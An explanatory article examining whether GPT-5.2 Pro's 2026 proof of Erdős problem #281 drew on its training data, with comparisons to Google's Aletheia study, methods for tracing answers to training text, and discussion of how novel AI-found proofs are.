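A model's mistakes sometimes suggest that it is imperfectly recalling a real text. In the Google study, the answer to #652 relied on a theorem attributed to a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir, which the team couldn't find. A 1998 paper by the same two contains a similar theorem, but with exponents 3/5 and 4/5 where the answer had 2/3 and 2/3. The argument still worked once the team corrected the exponents. The theorems used for #281 have no exponents or constants to get wrong, so we can't expect this kind of clue.

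### What the shared conversation shows

Somani shared the ChatGPT conversation publicly. People who opened it described a single prompt containing the problem, followed by about 41 minutes of reasoning and a complete proof. If they are right, Somani didn't suggest ergodic theory, which the problem statement doesn't mention.

Other users have done more to steer the model. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-5.2 made little progress when Barreto and Price told it that a problem was open, so they worded their prompts to make problems seem easier. Price also had a fresh instance of the chatbot check each solution, and repeated this until the result looked workable. Several rounds like these make it harder to tell where an idea came from.

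We can't infer much from the 41 minutes, because the model could have spent them on false starts, checking its work or reading web pages. OpenAI shows users only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the shared page isn't a full record of how the model arrived at the proof.

It is also unclear from the descriptions of the conversation whether the model searched the web. They mention no instruction against searching in Somani's prompt, whereas the prompt for Erdős problem #1196, quoted in the online discussion *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, included one. The announcement's phrase "no prior solutions found" implies that somebody looked for earlier solutions, but it doesn't show whether the model searched while working on the proof.

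A web search on 17 January would probably have helped the model only a little. KoishiChan hadn't yet posted the comment, and the website's entry for #281 recorded only easy facts. The model could have found a statement of Rogers' theorem, but its answer shows no sign of it. Web pages about ergodic theory could have supplied a hint or an exact statement of Birkhoff's theorem. A page with a full proof of #281 would have been a more serious concern, but nobody has found such a page.

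One possible test is to run the original model on #281 many times with web access switched off. If every run gave the same proof with the same odd details, memorisation would look more likely, though a model might also return to the same proof because Haar measure and Birkhoff's theorem are natural tools for the problem. Several different correct proofs would count against memorisation.

ChatGPT's ordinary interface is poorly suited to such a test. In the discussion of #1196, one user reported that ChatGPT took 20 minutes to answer the published prompt. Another got an answer with no visible thinking and wondered whether the site had stored the result or switched to a different model. A model with web access can also find a proof once it is online.

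### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has not published a list of the texts it used to train GPT-5.2 Pro. Its documents on the GPT-5 series name only categories, such as public internet text, material obtained through partners, and text that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. These are too broad to show whether a particular paper or book was included.

OpenAI's developer documentation gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, four and a half months before Somani's query. The model's training data contains little or nothing from after that date, so the forum comments of January 2026 can't have shaped what it learned in training.

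The 1936 paper and the 2005 preprint that states Rogers' theorem could have been in the training data, since both appeared well before the cutoff. Cambie's note is less likely to have been included because it is dated only five days before the cutoff. To judge whether the 1966 book *Sequences* was included, we would need to know whether OpenAI had a scanned or licensed copy.

An unknown source might also be unpublished. OpenAI's categories of training data include text from users, and somebody may have worked through a similar problem in a conversation with ChatGPT. Outsiders could not find such a conversation by searching the literature.

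### The Google study and "subconscious plagiarism"

When a model solves an old problem, it can be hard to detect what it borrowed from its training data. Feng and colleagues met this difficulty repeatedly. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open.

Aletheia's built-in checker marked 212 of its answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not experts in the relevant areas, first reviewed these quickly and left 27 for specialists to examine closely. In the final count, 12 of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, which left 200.

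| Result | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading that Erdős didn't intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Thirteen successes in 700 attempts is 1.9%, which agrees with Tao's estimate. In the first version of the paper, five of the 13 were apparently new solutions to all or part of a problem. In five others, Aletheia had found a published solution. In the remaining three, which the team called "independent rediscovery", Aletheia produced a proof and the team later found an older solution.

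Nine solutions had once appeared to be new. That number fell as the team and outside experts looked more closely at the literature and at the intended meaning of the problems. Quanta Magazine reported in August 2026 that the totals were four problems solved and nine with older solutions. The team spent longer checking whether a solution was already known, or addressed the intended problem, than checking whether it was correct.

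Feng and colleagues call it "subconscious plagiarism" when an AI system reproduces knowledge from its training without crediting the source. "Subconscious" is a metaphor. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts text better, but doesn't attach a citation to each thing the model learns. A model can therefore reproduce an idea without any sign of the source in its answer or visible reasoning.

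The three rediscoveries show how hard it is to recognise such cases.

| Problem | Older text | Evidence about a connection |
|---|---|---|
| #397 | A 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team | Essentially the same question |
| #659 | A 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer | Essentially the same result with one case missing, but the logs show no visit to the post |
| #1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai | The logs show no access to the paper, but mention its sequel many times |

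The team judged #1089 a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism. The 1981 paper answers the question in passing, and its authors apparently did not realise that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia's repeated references to the sequel suggest that its training had covered this small area of mathematics.

Problem #397 is also the one that Somani gave GPT-5.2 Pro before #281. It concerns the central binomial coefficients C(m), the numbers in the middle of the even rows of Pascal's triangle. Aletheia's answer was that, for every k ≥ 3,

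C(k) · C(2k − 2) · C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) · C(2k) · C(8k² − 8k + 1).

For k = 3, for instance, C(3) · C(4) · C(50) equals C(2) · C(6) · C(49). Feng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Aristotle, later found the same counterexample. The identity is easy to check, so both systems may have found it independently. But it is also the answer to a published contest problem, which both companies might have in their training data.

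The proof of #281 applies well-known theorems to a set defined directly by the problem, so two people who had never read each other's work could write nearly the same proof. It contains nothing as distinctive as the formula 8k² − 8k + 2, which could link an answer to an older text if it appeared in both.

Feng and colleagues scanned Aletheia's reasoning logs for all three rediscoveries to make sure that it hadn't taken the solution directly from the older text. This is a check on copying from a web page, but they acknowledge that they couldn't detect leakage from training. No comparable log is public for #281.

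In their account of #333, Aletheia reworded the argument of the 1977 paper by Erdős and Newman and cited the paper only in the last line. Without that citation, a reader who didn't know the paper could have mistaken the reworded argument for a new proof.

Problem #281 was still marked as open in December 2025, so it should have been among the 700 problems, but it isn't among the 13 successes. Google's Aletheia apparently neither proved it nor found that it follows from the older theorems. This is some further evidence that no ready-made solution was easy to find, although Aletheia and GPT-5.2 Pro had different training.

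The literature proof of #281 is also linked to this team through KoishiChan. Feng and colleagues describe KoishiChan's comment on #333 as their team's correction, made because Aletheia had already found the 1977 paper. They don't say how KoishiChan found the two theorems for #281. In their discussion they count #281 among the results that turned out to be redundant with the literature, but one of their tables still lists it as an autonomous solution.

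OpenAI's models had also found old solutions when a suitable text existed. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list ten Erdős problems for which GPT-5 located published solutions that the website had missed, and ten more for which it found notable partial progress. Problem #281 is on neither list, but we can't tell from this whether they tried it.

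### Tracing an answer to its training text

Researchers with access to a model's training data can search that as well as the literature, most simply by looking for exact matches. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which does this for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool uses an index of the whole training set to find long runs of words that also appear in a model's answer, and shows the documents that contain them. It favours runs of rarer words, since common phrases do little to identify a source. The search takes seconds, even though the training set has trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

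An exact match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The phrase "by Birkhoff's pointwise ergodic theorem" would match many textbooks and papers, and a model could have learned it from any or all of them.

A search for shared wording can miss a source that makes the same argument in different words. Tao's version of the ergodic proof has the same basic argument as GPT-5.2 Pro's but shares little of its vocabulary. If Tao's version had been an old paper in the training data, such a search would probably have missed it. The search could also miss a proof in French or one about sublattices of the plane.

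Another method compares texts by meaning. A program turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for passages whose numbers are close. This can find a paraphrase or a translation. For a proof, though, the search may mostly return texts on the same topic. A survey of covering congruences could rank above a paper that contains the crucial step but is about an unrelated dynamical system.

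Influence functions try to measure cause more directly. They estimate how much more likely a given answer would become if one training document had counted slightly more in training. For an answer y and a document d, the estimate is

influence of d on y ≈ ∇log p(y) · H⁻¹ ∇log p(d).

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a text, and ∇log p(y) is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the probability of y fastest. The matrix H describes how sharply the training error curves as the weights change. Roughly, a document has a large influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

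This method can detect a connection between texts that share no phrases. The main difficulty is the amount of computation it requires. For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it and usually examine only a sample of the training documents. They also need the model's weights, which OpenAI hasn't released for GPT-5.2 Pro.

In work presented in 2025, Laura Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to compare factual questions with simple mathematical reasoning in two language models from Cohere. The most influential training documents often contained the answers to the factual questions, but usually not to the reasoning questions. For reasoning questions, the influential documents tended to demonstrate a procedure, for example by working through a similar calculation, and the same documents often helped with several questions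 of the same type.

If the same holds for #281, tracing the proof's sources in the training data would mostly lead to textbook pages and papers that apply Haar measure, Birkhoff's theorem or compactness. That would support the view that the model combined standard methods. If one paper had much more influence than the rest, it would be worth reading closely for an earlier version of the argument.

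OpenAI has both the training data and the weights, so it could do either kind of search. An exact-match search is easier, and finding a full proof would settle the question, but finding nothing would do little to rule out a reworded source.

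## How novel was the model's contribution?

As far as anyone knows, GPT-5.2 Pro's proof is new, but two published theorems already implied the result, and the proof uses techniques that ergodic theorists have known for decades. The problem was also fairly easy for someone with the right background. Most attempts by language models on similar problems fail.

### Result, proof and technique

Mathematicians can mean at least three things when they call a piece of work new. The result is new if nobody had established the statement before. The proof is new if nobody had given that argument for it. The technique is new if the argument relies on an idea that mathematicians hadn't used before, at least on that kind of question. Work can be new in one of these senses but not the others. Most of the hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, for example, were new only as proofs.

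The result was new in the narrowest sense, because no known text from before January 2026 states that the answer to #281 is yes. But that answer follows from known theorems, which imply a stronger result than the model proved. Feng and colleagues thought it highly plausible that humans had already found most of the other AI solutions too, perhaps as unstated special cases of more general theorems, but hadn't thought them worth publishing.

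The model's proof is more likely to be novel than the result. Tao called it "rather different" from the literature proof, and it also works in the plane, where the literature proof fails. It could still turn out not to be new, since a paper on another subject may contain an ergodic proof of the same statement.

The proof uses only standard tools. The one step that took some thought was moving the problem to the profinite integers and shifting the classes there, which DeepSeek missed. So the model's contribution was mainly applying a known method to a question about covering congruences. Even that was a small step, because researchers studying B-free integers were already using Haar measure on a very similar group.

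Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a known solution to recombining known results in ways that can count as real research. The proof of #281 belongs somewhere in the middle, and it is hard to be more exact. They point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts can need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one.

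### How Tao's wiki classifies the proof

Tao moved #281 from Section 1 of the wiki, for problems that had apparently been open, to Section 2, for those with an earlier human solution. He did this because people had learned of an earlier proof in the literature, not because the model's proof had changed.

A problem's place in Section 1 is always provisional, because it depends on a search that found nothing. The label "open" on Bloom's website is provisional for the same reason. According to a description quoted by Feng and colleagues, it means in practice roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. Later searches can move a problem from Section 1 to Section 2, but it would move the other way only if the earlier solution turned out to be wrong or to answer a different question. Feng and colleagues therefore call their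 classification an upper bound on novelty.

The table for Section 2 also has a "Similar proofs?" column, which separates the novelty of the proof from that of the result. The entries vary a good deal.

| Problem | Earlier solution | Resemblance to earlier arguments | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| #333 | Yes | Similar | 2 |
| #897 | Yes | Similar | 2 |
| #1026 | Yes | Similar only after a further argument | 2 |
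| #1077 | Yes | Not similar | 2 |
| #281 | Yes, from two theorems together | "Rather different", according to Tao | 2 |
| #728 | None known | Close to work by Carl Pomerance | 1 |

Judging by Tao's remark, #281 is closest to #1077. The AI proof of #333, by contrast, is similar to the published solution, so it contains little that is new.

The most useful comparison is with #728, a question about when certain numbers are divisible by others. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved it, Tao wrote that nobody had found the solution in the literature, only similar results with similar proofs. He explained that there was no earlier solution because Erdős had misformulated the problem, and a version that matched his intention had existed for only a few months. In March 2026 Tao added that the methods were very similar to those in a 2014 paper by Pomerance, who had since written a short note showing that they also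 solve #728.

Problem #728 stayed in Section 1 because the wiki sorts by result, and its result is new even though the argument is familiar. #281 has an old result but an unfamiliar argument, so someone who cares more about where a model's ideas come from could reasonably rank it above #728.

An expert could get the answer to either #281 or #728 from older work, so one might call both "already solved", but #281 takes less further work. It follows from the statements of two theorems, without any need to look at their proofs. For #728, Pomerance had to go back to the methods of the 2014 paper and apply them to the new question. Mathematicians usually call the first kind of result a corollary and the second a new theorem with a known method, though the boundary isn't sharp.

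The wiki's editors later reorganised it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, counted the entries in a version with data up to 30 June 2026. Three of the new categories are for work in which the wiki labels the human involvement "non-significant":

- "AI standalone", with 57 problems, is for cases where nobody has identified comparable literature.
- "AI alongside literature", with 24, is for cases where someone identified it afterwards.
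- "AI building on literature", with 37, is for cases where people knew of it beforehand.

By these definitions, #281 belongs in the second category. Of the problems in the first two categories, about three in ten turned out to have comparable literature. That figure is rough, because the categories overlap and the wiki also includes partial, incorrect and unverified solutions. The new category names suit #281 better than the old ones, because "alongside literature" leaves open whether the model's argument resembles the older one, and "comparable literature" doesn't imply that somebody had written out a solution.

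### How hard was the problem?

Tao thought that a competent specialist in combinatorial ergodic theory could have solved #281. A few days before Somani's query, he had described a trade-off in AI work on Erdős problems between how much of the work the AI did and how difficult or novel the solution was. At one end, the solutions that AI found entirely by itself were short and mostly followed a standard technique. At the other end, humans wrote difficult research papers and used AI for secondary tasks such as code, references or pictures. In between, AI improved an existing solution or supplied key steps to human collaborators.

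The proof of #281 fits the first group well. It is short and uses a standard technique, and a model found it from one prompt. Tao added that for many problems in this group, though not all, people had found literature proving a very similar result by a similar method. Problem #281 is an exception because its literature proof uses a different method.

In the Google study, Feng and colleagues wrote that none of their five apparently new solutions would make a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. They concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. #281 probably stayed open for the same reason, since there was hardly any recorded work on it.

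But #281 wasn't trivial for the AI systems of the time. DeepSeek gave a wrong proof, and Google's Aletheia apparently found no correct one. Anyone who knows the two older theorems can finish the problem in minutes, but someone who doesn't know Rogers' theorem has to find the shift argument or something equivalent, which is harder. The model took this route only because it didn't find the easier one.

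### Successes and failures

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) repeats the warning that failures go unreported. People also often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much humans helped and how much of the solution was in earlier literature.

For #281, we know more than usual about the last two because of the shared conversation and KoishiChan's comment. The number of attempts is harder to establish. The conversation shows the attempt that worked, but not how often other people had tried #281 or how many other problems Somani had tried.

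Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven's website *Problem Hunting with LLMs* records failures as well as successes. Most of its early entries were attempts by GPT-5.2 Pro. According to The Decoder, the site showed a success rate of 1 to 2 percent, in line with Tao's estimate. The site marks a problem as "solved" when a model produces a claimed solution. Separate labels record any review of that solution, including "accepted" for a correct solution with a citation, "known" for one that reproduces an existing result, and "trivial" for one that follows immediately from standard results. It isn't obvious which label suits #281, because the answer follows immediately from older theorems but the model's proof doesn't use them.

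Other tests gave very different rates, depending on the problems and on what the testers counted.

| Test | Problems attempted | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 listed as open | 13, of which 5 were apparently new |
| A Google DeepMind agent, announced May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, best of five systems, 2026 | 68 chosen for interest and difficulty | 3% |
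| First Proof, second batch, 2026 | 10 with unpublished human solutions | 7 solved by at least one of four systems |

The success rate in the first row depends on which solutions are counted. *From Solvers to Research* objects to treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia only found in the literature. Without those, the rate is 1.1 percent, and if we count only the five that seemed new, it is 0.7 percent. A success like #281 would count toward the 1.1 percent but not the 0.7 percent.

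The second row has a similar problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements came from seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. In their own test, each system had one attempt and up to $300 per problem, and four of the five systems solved nothing. For the First Proof problems, by contrast, each contributor already had a proof that had never appeared online. Models did much better on these problems, which suggests that the low rates for Erdős problems depend as much on the problems as on the models.

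We can learn little about a single problem from averages like these. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem each time it tries. If 50 users each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 percent, and that user's conversation is the one the public will see. The public could also see a success like this if the model solved the problem nearly every time, so we can't tell from Somani's conversation how reliably GPT-5.2 Pro could prove #281.

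The proof of #281 shows that GPT-5.2 Pro could sometimes find and carry out an argument of this kind without help, but because of selection, it can't be used to estimate how often. Selection doesn't affect the proof's correctness or its similarity to the proof in the literature.

### What people contributed

As far as is known, nobody gave the model a mathematical idea for the proof. Bloom had put the problem online in a usable form, and Somani chose it and wrote the prompt. Tao and KoishiChan later did most of the work of checking the proof and relating it to the literature.

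In the 2026 essay, Tao divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and eventually making the result part of the standard theory. For #281, the model found a proof, and Tao's translation covered the verification and much of the explanation.

This much attention from an expert is unusual. Tao writes that websites such as Bloom's contain dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that for a substantial number of them no expert has volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it. Some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to do so. If no expert had vouched for the proof of #281, its novelty would probably have remained unknown, because the announcement of a correct proof led people to look at the older literature.

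### A minor rediscovery or a useful proof?

On an unfavourable reading, the episode was a rediscovery of little importance. Few people had cared about #281, and older theorems already implied a stronger result. Feng and colleagues suggest that AI solutions to Erdős problems often duplicate older work because they are so simple that they would have attracted little attention if a human had found them. If a human had submitted the ergodic proof to a journal, a referee would probably have replied that the result is a corollary of known theorems.

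On a more favourable reading, the model found an independent proof that works in settings where the older one fails, and the search that followed benefited mathematics. Tao's blog post and Kucheriaviy's paper drew attention back to Rogers' theorem, which Wikipedia's *Rogers sieving theorem* describes as a former folk theorem whose value was recognised after more than half a century.

The second reading should credit KoishiChan and Tao with recovering Rogers' theorem, which the model's proof doesn't mention. The proof gave them a reason to look closely at #281, but any other announcement about the problem might have done the same, as the mistaken claim about #333 had shown. Later work has built on Rogers' theorem, but it doesn't seem to have built on the ergodic proof to the same extent so far.

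Tao's essay helps explain why both readings are tempting. He lists several goals of mathematics, including solving open problems, developing techniques and adding to shared knowledge, and argues that progress on one used to bring progress on the others. The model's proof of #281 has very little value as the solution of an open problem. It has somewhat more as an addition to shared knowledge, because mathematicians now have two proofs and a useful lemma that most of them hadn't known. The unfavourable reading is right about the importance of the result, but "rediscovery" describes the proof poorly, since nobody has found an earlier version of it.

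### Later results with newer methods

Later in 2026, AI systems produced proofs whose methods experts did consider new. One was a proof of Erdős problem #1196, which is about primitive sets (sets of integers in which no member divides another). Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao explains that everyone who had worked on the problem had begun with the same standard steps. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this type of question. The raw proof was poorly written, and experts had to work out what it meant. Both this proof and the proof of #281 used a known tool from another area, but people had seriously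 tried #1196 and missed the approach, whereas hardly anyone seems to have tried #281.

The difference is clearer still with the unit distance problem. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart is at most n^(1+o(1)), which grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this using algebraic number theory, which, according to Quanta Magazine, nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that". Four mathematicians, including Bloom, later used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Adamczewski and Bloom count the unit distance result among three that mark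 a "watershed moment", in contrast to the many obscure Erdős problems that AI had solved with small changes to well-known techniques. By 29 October, Epoch AI (2026) listed as solved 17 of the 68 difficult problems that Bloom had selected in August. The proof of #281 came only months earlier, but it belongs with the obscure problems because the result was a corollary and the proof produced no new method.
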